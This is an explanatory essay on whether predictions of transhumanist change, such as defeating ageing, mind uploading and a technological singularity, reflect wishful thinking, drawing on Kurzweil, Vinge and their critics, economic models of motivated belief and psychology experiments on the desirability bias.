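# Wishful thinking and evidence in predictions that human nature will be transformed

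## What is predicted, and the charge of wishful thinking

A transformation forecast is a prediction that technology will change basic human traits: that people will stop ageing, that a mind will continue in a computer after its brain is gone, or that people and machines will merge. Many of the forecasters are transhumanists, who believe people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Critics say the forecasts express a wish, usually the wish not to die, and that the evidence is an afterthought. Much of the dispute is about the singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee.

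The wish to overcome human limits is old. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who finds a herb of immortality on the sea bed and loses it to a snake. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet made something closer to a forecast. He suggested that medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit, until people died only of extraordinary accidents or of an ever slower wearing out, though he added that they would not become immortal. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", applied it to the belief that the human species can transcend itself "if it wishes". Condorcet was talking about what might happen and Huxley about what people might choose, which are easy to confuse.

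In *Defining Transhumanism*, a message to an online discussion list, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) separated expecting the change from wanting it. He proposed to define transhumanism as the expectation that, within a century or two, new technologies will probably change the world so much that our descendants "will in many ways no longer be 'human.'" The definition covers what economists call positive beliefs, which concern what is or will be, and leaves out normative ones, which concern what ought to be. Someone who expects the change therefore fits the definition whether they dread it or welcome it. If the definition also required wanting the change, everyone in the group would both want and expect it by definition, and nobody could ask whether the wanting leads to the expecting.

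Hanson noticed that hardly anyone seemed to both expect the change and dread it, and he offered three explanations. Most people who accept the forecast may also accept the transhumanists' values. Those who expect something terrible may prefer not to think about it, leaving the discussion to optimists. Or most people, perhaps including Hanson's own side, may choose their factual beliefs to suit their values. Only the last explanation reflects badly on how the forecasters reason. When another member of the list objected that he knew many people who expected big change and thought technology was terrible, Hanson asked where their web pages and thoughtful articles were.

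But "in many ways no longer human" is an easy standard to meet. In *What Is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom doubts that human nature was ever constant, and counts speech, writing, printing and modern medicine among the inventions that changed who people are. By that standard transformation is routine, and we learn little from a forecast of more. The forecasts accused of wishful thinking are much more specific about which trait will change, how, and often in what year.

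### The predicted changes

The prediction about ageing is usually that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. At present, medical progress gives back only part of each year a person lives. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, a report on the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, uses five months as an illustrative figure, which leaves a net loss of seven. At twelve months the loss is zero, and above twelve, remaining life expectancy rises as the person ages. Because this is a claim about a rate, a population could in principle reach escape velocity in one decade and lose it in the next. Reaching it would not make people immortal, since they would still die of accidents, violence and infections, as Ynetnews' *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* makes clear in setting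 out Kurzweil's position. Condorcet made a similar reservation.

Mind uploading means copying the working of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008), Hofstadter described how Kurzweil expects this to work. Trillions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and report its wiring. This would produce a very large table of data, which a general-purpose program would use to simulate the firing of the neurons. Hofstadter found it ironic that the scheme doesn't need cognitive science, since nobody would have to understand the mind to copy it.

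Kurzweil also predicts a less demanding alternative to uploading, which he calls "You 2". The Romanian outlet Mediafax describes it as a simulation of a particular person, built by about the end of this decade from the messages, photographs and videos that person has left online, without using information from the brain. Even if the simulation talked convincingly, that might not show whether it was the person or an imitation.

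Merging keeps the original person and adds to them. Kurzweil predicts that brain–computer interfaces will bring artificial components into people's decisions during the 2030s. He expects nanorobots to then enter the brain through the capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to digital systems. By the 2040s and 2050s, the same technology would let people rebuild their bodies for greater strength and endurance.

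Superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any human's, would be a change in machines, but forecasters rely on it to bring about the changes they predict in people. The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965. A machine that surpassed every person in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Kurzweil also counts on AI to defeat ageing. He told an interviewer that computers would generate millions of possible answers to each medical problem and test them all, and that by 2030 trials would run on "simulated humans". The predictions about people are therefore linked. If machine intelligence stalls, or if it arrives but human biology proves hard to simulate, the predicted dates for defeating ageing and for merging with machines both slip.

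### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) launched the modern discussion. Its author, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become intelligent in their own right, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He based the timing largely on the steady improvement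 of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend.

He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s.

The charge that these people simply want to live forever fits Vinge poorly. He is very nearly the writer Hanson could not find. He thought things might get "pretty bad", with the physical extinction of the human race possible, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He discusses immortality as part of the best outcome anyone could ask for, but immediately finds problems with it. A mind that stayed at the same capacity would look, after a few thousand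 years, like "a repeating tape loop", while a mind that kept growing might have little fellow feeling left for the person it began as. He did admit that the vision matched "many of our happiest dreams", but if a wish shaped his forecast, it was much more mixed than a fear of dying.

Kurzweil is more hopeful and more exact. He expects human-level AI in 2029, longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s and the singularity in 2045. His statements differ on what AI will be able to do by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as saying that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do." According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* claimed only that an AI would pass a basic version of the Turing test by that date, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not reliably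 tell it from a person. A system could pass that test years before it could do everything people do.

Kurzweil's 2045 date goes back to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge into one system, while Vinge's singularity requires only that a superhuman intelligence exist, whether or not people are part of it. Kurzweil's figures for the gain also vary. In one statement he predicts that human intelligence will grow a billionfold by 2045, and in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he puts the growth at "many millions-fold". He gives no scale in either passage that would let anyone check the figure. He defends the timetable with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress is exponential.

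The Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in September 2026 that he stood by his dates of 2029 and 2045 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). A few months earlier, at 78, he had predicted that escape velocity would come in about 2032, when people would "get back at least a year" for each year lived.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI no longer looks eccentric. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning human-level AI, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. But his forecast is only about AI, and someone could accept it while thinking Kurzweil's dates for ageing and merging absurd. Bostrom noted in 2005 that transhumanists themselves disagreed about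 the singularity. Some thought it likely, while others doubted that AI would ever bring very sudden change.

### The critics' case

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, combines nearly every part of the complaint, and its title likens the forecast to a religious hope. The essay accuses Kurzweil and others who hope to live indefinitely of "gaping, take-my-word-for-it extrapolations" and of a poor grasp of neuroscience and physiology. Its main objection is that they predict fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting."

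The essay accepts that the brain is a very odd computer and that re-creating consciousness in a machine is "a matter of time", but it disputes how much time. It argues that people obsessed with their own mortality need a conscious machine within 25 years, because one that arrives in 400 years is no use to them. The wish is supposed to explain the predicted date, which leaves the underlying idea mostly intact. This seems a better accusation than the usual one, that people believe in the singularity because they would like it to be true, since it identifies the part of the forecast that a wish should affect.

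Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil is terrified by his own mortality and that his "desperate hopes seriously cloud his scientific objectivity." He was judging Kurzweil's motives from the outside, with little evidence beyond the intensity of Kurzweil's stated hopes. A transhumanist could make the same charge against Hofstadter, who was frank about his own hopes. He said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence in the preceding thirty years, and that he preferred a world in which computers were still very stupid. He guessed that uploading was at least centuries off, but insisted that he did not know.

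The science journalist John Horgan mixed the two kinds of complaint. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, written around 2010, he called the singularity a "cult" and said that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith did not make resurrection more credible. Yet he said that his scepticism came from comparing Kurzweil's claims with what was happening in science. For example, Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome and the compressed genome takes up only about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent a decade or two discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that the first draft of the human genome had brought medicine little of the promised benefit after ten years. This is a real argument about pace, but it relies on the state of research in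 2010 and needs checking again for any forecast made today.

Horgan ended with another suspicion, that Kurzweil might no longer believe his own forecasts and was repeating them to sell books, supplements and courses. That would not be wishful thinking, which requires believing the forecasts out of hope. A critic who accuses Kurzweil of both needs to say when each charge applies.

Other critics said little about the forecasters' psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom IEEE Spectrum consulted for the same report, objected that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. The magazine ran *Singular Simplicity*, an essay by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), under a line calling the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

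### Two claims in one charge

These critics use "wishful thinking" to make two different claims. The first is that people believe the forecast because they want it to come true. The second is that the evidence does not justify their confidence. Hofstadter makes the first claim in his remark about desperate hopes, and Pinker makes the second in his objection. The introduction to IEEE Spectrum's report makes both within a few sentences, so that each appears to prove the other.

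Whether a belief came from a wish is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a father is sure that his daughter has passed an exam because he cannot bear to think otherwise. If 95 candidates in 100 pass and she did well on every practice paper, the evidence justifies about that much confidence, even though hope produced his belief. Suppose a clerk in the exam office, who has never met the daughter and doesn't care how she did, is just as sure because he read the pass rate off the wrong line of a table. His belief has no support, although no wish was involved.

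The two claims therefore need different evidence. To establish the first, a critic has to show that hope shifts people's estimates in general and that it shifted these forecasters' estimates in particular. Kurzweil's fear of death, however intense, is only the start of such a case. To establish the second, the critic has to examine the measured trends, how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, and the linking assumption, which is the premise that connects the measured quantity to the predicted change. That work would be the same if the forecaster had no wish to live longer.

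The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts that a singularity is near, is one of the few critics to separate people's motives for a belief from the evidence for it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he grants that emotions and life experiences colour his own perceptions as much as Kurzweil's, but he gives his reasons so that others can try to refute them.

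## What wishful thinking is and how strongly it moves predictions

The claim that hope shifted a forecast is causal. It means the forecaster would have given a lower probability or a later date if they had not cared about the outcome. Critics are seldom this precise. They treat several different states of mind as one, and some of these are not faults in a forecaster.

### Illusion, wishful thinking, magic and hope

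In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a prominent part in motivating it. Such a belief can still be true. One of his examples is a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her, which is unlikely but has occasionally happened. Freud also wrote of wish fulfilment, in which the mind pictures a wish as already satisfied, as he thought it did in dreams. This can also happen in a daydream, without the daydreamer believing anything about the future.

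Wishful thinking, which psychologists also call the desirability bias, means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, treat it as one kind of motivated reasoning, which is any influence of a person's aims on how they gather and weigh evidence. Other aims, such as fitting in with sceptical friends or avoiding disappointment, can push an estimate down.

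Magical thinking is the belief that a result will happen without any causal process that could produce it. Hope requires only that a person wants something and thinks it possible. A patient can hope that a drug will work while accepting the doctor's estimate that it has a one-in-fifty chance.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman signs up for cryonics. After her death, a company will store her body at a very low temperature in case future medicine can revive her. She puts the chance of revival at 5%.

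A woman who signs up for cryonics and gives revival a 5% chance is not necessarily a wishful thinker. If revival would be worth more to her than twenty times the fee, a 5% chance of it is worth the fee. She clearly hopes to be revived, and she may also imagine waking up in 2200 to meet her great-great-grandchildren. That fantasy is wish fulfilment in Freud's sense, but it doesn't change her estimate. She would be thinking magically if she felt that membership protected her from dying this year. Her estimate relies on a causal story, in which the cold preserves enough of the brain's structure for some future technique to repair it. That story may be a bad one, but believing it would then be an ordinary mistake, not magical thinking.

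Whether she is a wishful thinker depends on the figure she would have given if she had not cared. If that is also 5%, the wish had no effect. If it is 0.7%, the wish raised her estimate about sevenfold, although 5% still sounds modest. So neither her low estimate nor the fact that she paid the fee shows whether she is a wishful thinker. If she reads only the company's brochures because she has told her family about the plan and would hate to back down, that is motivated reasoning, but her aim is to avoid embarrassment. In Freud's sense, her belief that she has a real chance is an illusion if the wish is a large part of why she holds it, even if the doctors of 2200 do revive her.

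The company's interest in her fee is a separate matter, because a salesman can know the exact odds and still profit from her optimism. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, Augias and Barreto (2022) analyse a similar case, in which a financial broker designs reports about a risky product for a client who thinks wishfully. The broker judges the risk accurately and knows about the client's bias. They conclude that a broker who wants to sell the product always does better with a wishful investor than with one who follows the rules of probability. A seller may come to believe his own claims, but his income alone doesn't show that he has. Horgan's suspicion that Kurzweil repeats his forecasts to sell books and supplements is likewise about a commercial motive.

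### A model of choosing what to believe

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) starts from the idea that people feel pleasure or dread now about what they expect later, so believing that a good outcome is likely makes them feel better. But a belief is harder to hold the further it lies from the evidence, so people settle on one between what they wish and what the evidence supports.

Take an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Let p be the probability that an objective observer would give it, and q the probability that the person adopts. Let u be how much better things would be for the person if it happened than if it didn't, and let c be the cost of distorting a belief. The person chooses q to make this as large as possible:

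q × u − c × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first part is the pleasure of anticipation. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. At the best choice of q, a slight further increase would add as much to the cost as to the pleasure, which gives:

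q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(u/c)

With any number of possible outcomes, q for each outcome is proportional to p × exp(u/c), scaled so that the probabilities add to one. Caplin and Leahy write θ instead of 1/c. Augias and Barreto derive the same formula in a more general setting.

Suppose p is 5% and u/c is 2. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, the odds become 7.4 to 19, and q is about 28%. The wishful thinker, with no new evidence, raises the probability as much as someone following probability theory would after seeing evidence that is 7.4 times as likely when the outcome is coming as when it isn't.

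The formula applies equally to people who dread an outcome, for whom u is negative:

| Evidence-based probability | Belief of someone who wants it (u/c = 2) | Belief of someone who dreads it (u/c = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 27% | 73% | 5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 99% | 55% |

Two people with the same evidence can therefore end up at 73% and 5%. Augias and Barreto use this to explain how voters polarise after hearing the same public information. It also matters for the dispute between forecasters and critics. Hofstadter disliked the prospect of intelligent machines, which gave him a reason to lower his estimate, just as Kurzweil has a reason to raise his.

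A hopeful person's distortion, measured in percentage points, is largest for an outcome that is somewhat less likely than not (a probability of about 27% in this example). It nearly vanishes for outcomes that are almost certain. An outcome with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, which is why Caplin and Leahy write that "wishful thinking is not magical thinking." That conclusion depends on how they measure the penalty for departing from the evidence-based belief. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, allow other measures. Under some of them, a person gives the best outcome of all a positive probability even if the evidence-based belief rules it out. Under some, they also give zero probability to a possible outcome they would hate. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a strong enough wish could make someone believe in the impossible.

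### Why distant forecasts look vulnerable

In the model, distortion grows when the stakes are high and beliefs are easy to distort. If u/c rises from 2 to 4, a person whose evidence supports a probability of 5% ends up believing 74%. Forecasts that technology will defeat death seem to meet both conditions, and it is hard to think of a higher stake for someone who wants to go on living.

Economists disagree about what limits wishful thinking. For Caplin and Leahy, a wishful belief is harder to hold when evidence would easily expose it. They expect wishful thinking to be strongest where people have little experience of the matter, or where several theories compete and little evidence separates them. Nobody has lived through the end of ageing, for example, and experts disagree about whether it will come. Caplin and Leahy also suggest picturing a person who chooses which expert to believe, and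 who finds this harder the further the expert is from mainstream opinion. A hopeful reader who finds one well-qualified optimist can adopt that expert's view instead of inventing one.

Other economists, among them Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), see the harm of a false belief in the bad decisions that follow from it. This harm is also small for most believers, since someone who expects a singularity in 2045 can still go to work and pay the mortgage. It is large for the few who act on the forecast, for instance by not saving for old age.

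Krizan and Windschitl add that people restrain their bias when they know that someone will check the prediction, partly because they don't want to be badly wrong. Someone making a forecast for 2150 has less reason for restraint, since they will probably be dead by then. Kurzweil's best-known dates are much nearer, and he may well live to be told if he is wrong. On this reasoning, he should restrain his bias more than someone who forecasts for a remote year.

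The model also applies to the woman and her cryonics contract. Suppose revival is worth 2 and the fee is 0.1, both in units of c. If she followed the evidence strictly, she would sign whenever the chance of revival was above 5%. Under the rule that Augias and Barreto derive for a wishful person's choices, she signs whenever it is above about 1.6%. The bias favours signing because signing offers both the best possible result and the widest spread between good and bad results. A company can therefore sell to her with weaker evidence than it would need for a customer less prone to wishful thinking.

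An observer would have trouble detecting wishful thinking from choices alone, because a wishful thinker in Caplin and Leahy's model makes exactly the same choices as an unbiased person with a greater taste for long shots. To tell them apart, we would need to know the person's stated probabilities as well as their purchases, and it would help to know when they stated them. Caplin and Leahy cite a study by Knox and Inkster (1968), who interviewed people at a racetrack and found that bettors who had placed their bets gave their horse better odds than bettors still in line did. Committing to a choice may therefore raise a person's confidence in it.

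### What the experiments found

To show that a wish raised a prediction, an experimenter has to vary the wish and keep everything else the same. Krizan and Windschitl explain that other evidence is weaker because people can be too optimistic when they are badly informed, and can want and expect the same thing for reasons unrelated to bias. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishes may explain this, but some people may have supported the man they expected to win, and the same news may have shaped both their preferences and their predictions.

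Wishful thinking is also harder to identify when people have some control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she can reasonably raise her estimate of her chances. A biologist who wants to defeat ageing and spends her career on it can raise her estimate too, though probably by very little. Krizan and Windschitl therefore included only studies in which the researchers manipulated how desirable an outcome was and the participants had no real control over it. They found 17 reports of such studies.

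Most of the experiments used games of chance. In 1951 the psychologist Rose Marks told children how many picture cards were in each pack and asked whether they expected to draw one. A picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. A later version with undergraduates found a much smaller difference, 61% against 48% across all the packs.

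Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples with 841 participants, excluding children, and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't, a moderate effect. The effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a prediction. People who wanted a card to come up were more likely to predict that it would, but they didn't rate its chances any higher. Across the nine samples that measured probability or confidence, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and half the effects went in the opposite direction.

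One explanation is that participants were guessing. If half the cards are marked, the odds favour neither answer, so a participant who has to name one may pick the one they would like. The effect tended to be largest at even odds, which fits this explanation. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) also supported this "biased-guessing" account. The result for probabilities contradicts Caplin and Leahy less than it might seem to, since they say there is little room for wishful thinking about a coin that everybody knows is fair.

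Competitions between people leave more room for wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl found a small effect on stated probabilities, 0.20 standard deviations, but from only five samples and 409 participants, and the results varied widely. In two experiments by Price, participants put into arbitrary teams rated their own side's chances in a darts contest 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy topics, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music, but their wishes had no effect overall. Krizan and Windschitl could not calculate effect sizes for two further experiments, neither of which showed a significant effect.

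The difference between predictions and probabilities matters for transformation forecasts because the famous ones are predictions. Kurzweil names a year, and he doesn't usually give separate probabilities that ageing will be under control by 2032 and by 2060. The laboratory evidence suggests that wanting an outcome affects what people say will happen much more than how likely they think it is. A critic who wants to know whether a forecaster is really deceiving himself should ask him for probabilities.

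### Strong wishes and repeated feedback

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied American football fans, who already cared about the outcomes and so had more to wish for than a few points in a card game. In each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and points margin of every game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, with larger errors reducing the payment, and the best predictor each week received a $50 gift card. The analysis covered the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

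The fans predicted wins for their favourite teams 69% of the time, but those teams won exactly half of their games on average. The bias appeared every week and was as strong after four months of results as after four weeks. Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their own team would win, but they remained too optimistic about the total. Massey and colleagues think experience may give people both better information and better material for justifying the answer they want.

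Several findings indicate that the wish was responsible. Being a fan of a team raised the chance of predicting a win by 19 percentage points, or 16 after adjusting for the bookmakers' forecast, the strength of the team and how well the fan knew it. The more a fan said they wanted that week's win, the more likely they were to predict it. The bias was largest where the result was most open. When objective observers would pick a team 30% of the time, its own fans picked it about half the time, and when observers would pick it 50% of the time, fans picked it roughly 70% of the time.

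This is good evidence that predictions can stay biased even when the wish is strong, feedback is constant and people are paid for accuracy. But the researchers couldn't assign people to teams at random, so some unmeasured difference between fans might explain part of the result. Fans may also have picked their team out of loyalty without believing it would win. Massey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but reply that such loyalty would be odd, because it would have to extend to teams a fan merely likes and fade when the team is very likely to win or lose. According to *Not by desire alone*, this work and a 2013 experiment that assigned desires at random have eased the doubts raised by Krizan and Windschitl's review. That seems fair for predictions, but the review found little evidence of wishful thinking in probability estimates, which the football study didn't ask for.

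Professionals may be prone to wishful thinking too. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1990 survey of Japanese firms by Ito, in which exporters tended to expect a weaker yen and importers a stronger one, so each group expected the change that would profit it. But the two groups may also have been following different information, so this is the kind of correlation that Krizan and Windschitl warn about.

### Fear

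The wish in most transformation forecasts is to avoid something terrible. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) is especially relevant because it tested people under threat of harm. Across five experiments, a total of 1,714 participants saw a pattern on a screen and said which of two types it was, with a bonus for a correct answer. In the first experiment, one type meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. In the others, the threat was a loss of money. Answers did not affect whether the shock or the loss came, so participants had every reason to report what they saw.

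Engelmann and colleagues switched which type of pattern was dangerous between trials, so that differences in how hard the patterns were to recognise couldn't explain the result. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. In the first four experiments, participants were significantly worse at recognising dangerous patterns. In the fifth, which compared losses with gains, participants again showed wishful thinking about losses but were, if anything, slightly pessimistic about gains. The researchers suggest that earlier laboratory studies had mixed results because nearly all of them offered people rewards.

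This supports the critics in one respect. The fear of death is much more like the threat of a shock than the prospect of a prize, so it is the kind of motive that seems to produce wishful thinking. People who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking. But the tendency varied a good deal between people and was stable within each person, so we can infer little about any particular forecaster from the average effect.

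The experiments also tested the conditions that make distant forecasts look vulnerable. Based on their model, Engelmann and colleagues expected wishful thinking to increase with the harm and with the ambiguity of the evidence, and to decrease when accuracy paid more. More ambiguous evidence did increase wishful thinking. Bigger losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. In the first three experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but no less wishful. Higher bonuses reduced the bias only in the fourth experiment, where participants could view the evidence for as long as they liked and so gather more information.

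So the argument from high stakes and weak penalties is weaker than the formula suggests. Unclear evidence is the condition for wishful thinking with the best experimental support, and much of the evidence for long-range forecasts is unclear. The fourth experiment also suggests that paying or shaming forecasters into accuracy will help only where they can find better evidence.

A fair amount of evidence also counts against a general effect. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, concluded from a model and an experiment that wishful thinking is pervasive and affects decisions large and small. But Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate an earlier version of his finding in 2022 and found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Barron found no sign that people updated more readily on good news about winning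 money than on bad. Together, these studies make it hard to argue that wishful thinking affects every belief about the future. It shows up most reliably when people have to give a definite answer, the evidence is unclear, and they either already care a lot or face something unpleasant.

### From cards and shocks to ageing and uploading

None of these experiments asked about ageing, mind uploading or superintelligence. A survey could find that people who fear death more are keener on life extension, which wouldn't be surprising, but it would measure what they want, which Hanson separated from what they expect. Even if the survey asked what people expected, a correlation with fear of death wouldn't show which led to the other. Someone convinced by longevity research may start to want the extra years, and may resent death more once it seems avoidable. Most respondents would also be members of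 the public, who don't publish forecasts.

In a better test, researchers would remind a random half of the participants of their own mortality, then ask everyone how likely medicine is to reach longevity escape velocity by a date such as 2050. A difference between the groups would show that fear can change this estimate, but not that it changed Kurzweil's. Comparing the dates forecasters choose with their own ages gives more direct evidence about them.

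We can check whether the effects in these studies are large enough to support the critics' argument. Being a fan multiplied the odds of predicting a football team's win by about 2.3 when objective observers would pick that team 30% or 50% of the time. Suppose a wish did the same to a probability. This is a generous assumption, given how little probabilities moved in the laboratory. An evidence-based 5% would become 11%, and 1% would become a little over 2%. Reaching the illustrative 28% would take a wish more than twice as strong on the model's scale, and turning 1% into 90% would take one that multiplied the odds by nearly 900.

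The wish to go on living may well be far stronger than the wish to win on Sunday, although the experiments with larger losses don't support the idea that a stronger motive produces a larger bias. A wish could also repeatedly influence what someone reads, whom they argue with and which objections they answer, and a study that lasts an hour or a season would miss most of that. But if a forecaster is nearly certain of something that is only a few percent likely on the evidence, wishful thinking of the size psychologists have measured explains only a small part of the gap. The rest probably comes from a mistake that someone with no fear of death could also make, such as trusting a trend too far or relying on a weak linking assumption.

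## Whether a wish or a likeness to religion counts against a prediction

Many critics don't wait to find out how far a wish shifted a forecast. They argue that once we know a forecaster longs for an outcome, we can disregard his prediction of it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Applied to Kurzweil, it goes like this:

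1. Kurzweil believes that people will soon stop ageing because he wants it to happen.
2. Wanting something to happen is no guide to whether it will.
3. Therefore his belief is unjustified.

### From a wish to an unjustified belief

The word "because" in the first premise covers very different cases. Suppose a wish as strong as a football fan's raised a forecaster's estimate from 5% to 11%. A critic could fairly ask him to give up the extra six points, but the wish doesn't explain the first five. To discredit the whole belief, the critic has to show that the forecaster would have given the outcome almost no chance if he hadn't cared about it, or that he would have kept his belief whatever the evidence. That is hard to show if the forecaster has published several books of reasons, though he may have found those reasons after forming the belief.

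The second premise is mostly true. One exception is that people who want a treatment will pay for research into it, and Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, notes that the rate of progress depends partly on funding. A wish that millions of people share may therefore make an outcome a little more likely, but it doesn't help predict when the outcome will happen. Bostrom's history of the wish for immortality goes back about four thousand years and includes Taoist schools in China that sought physical immortality through magic and alchemy. People wanted to escape death just as much in earlier centuries, when they had no means of doing so, so their wanting it now is not evidence about whether this century is different.

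Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a wish can lead someone to good evidence. Suppose a woman's cat has been missing for a week. Her neighbours have given up, but she can't bear to stop looking, and she finds fresh paw prints behind the shed. Without the wish she would not believe that the cat is alive, yet the paw prints support her belief. If she had found nothing and believed it anyway, her belief would have rested on the wish alone. A biologist who works on ageing because he dreads growing old could be in either position, and we would have to look at his results to find out which.

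A suspect origin can remove support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Freud accepted that even the beliefs he called illusions could be true. The usual reply to debunking arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. A critic who infers "this won't happen" from "Kurzweil wants this" does commit it, but the argument above does not, because it concludes only that the belief is unjustified.

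If a man's bathroom scales read 70 kilograms and he then discovers that the needle is stuck, he has lost his reason for thinking he weighs 70 kilograms, but he hasn't learned that he doesn't. He should go back to whatever he thought before he stepped on. Similarly, a reader who expects longevity escape velocity by 2032 only because Kurzweil does should, if she stops trusting him, go back to her earlier opinion. She probably thought such a large claim was unlikely, so her confidence can fall a long way without any new evidence about ageing. A reader who has studied the biology for herself has much less reason to change her mind.

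### What a motive does to testimony

When we have only a forecaster's word for a prediction, the weight we give it should depend on how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks some change has a 10% chance of coming soon. The forecaster has a 90% chance of saying "soon" if the change is coming soon, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because he wants it so much. Out of 1,000 such changes, 100 would be coming soon. He would say "soon" about 90 of those, but also about 720 of the other 900. Only 90 of his 810 predictions would be right, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 11%.

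A more careful forecaster would say "soon" with probability 0.7 if the change is coming soon and 0.1 if it isn't. He announces 70 of the 100 changes that are coming soon and 90 of the 900 that aren't, so 70 of his 160 announcements are right, and a listener who hears one should put the chance of the change at about 44%. His announcements are much stronger evidence, though he misses more of the changes that are coming.

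By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.1 for the eager forecaster and 7 for the careful one. Even ten independent eager forecasters would raise the listener's probability only to about 27%, less than one careful forecaster would. In practice, eager forecasters have usually read each other's books, so the tenth adds hardly any evidence. An eager forecaster provides more evidence when he declines to say "soon", which should lower the listener's 10% to about 5%.

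A strong wish doesn't necessarily make someone an eager forecaster in this sense. Someone desperate to live to 200 may still be strict about evidence, while someone with no interest in the matter may predict that everything will happen soon because he expects every upward trend to continue. A forecaster's record is the best guide to the two probabilities, and motive is a rough substitute when there is no record.

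If a forecaster publishes an argument, we can check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. When Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the brain must be fairly simple, Horgan answered with what geneticists and neuroscientists had found. The strength of Horgan's answer doesn't depend on how long Kurzweil hopes to live.

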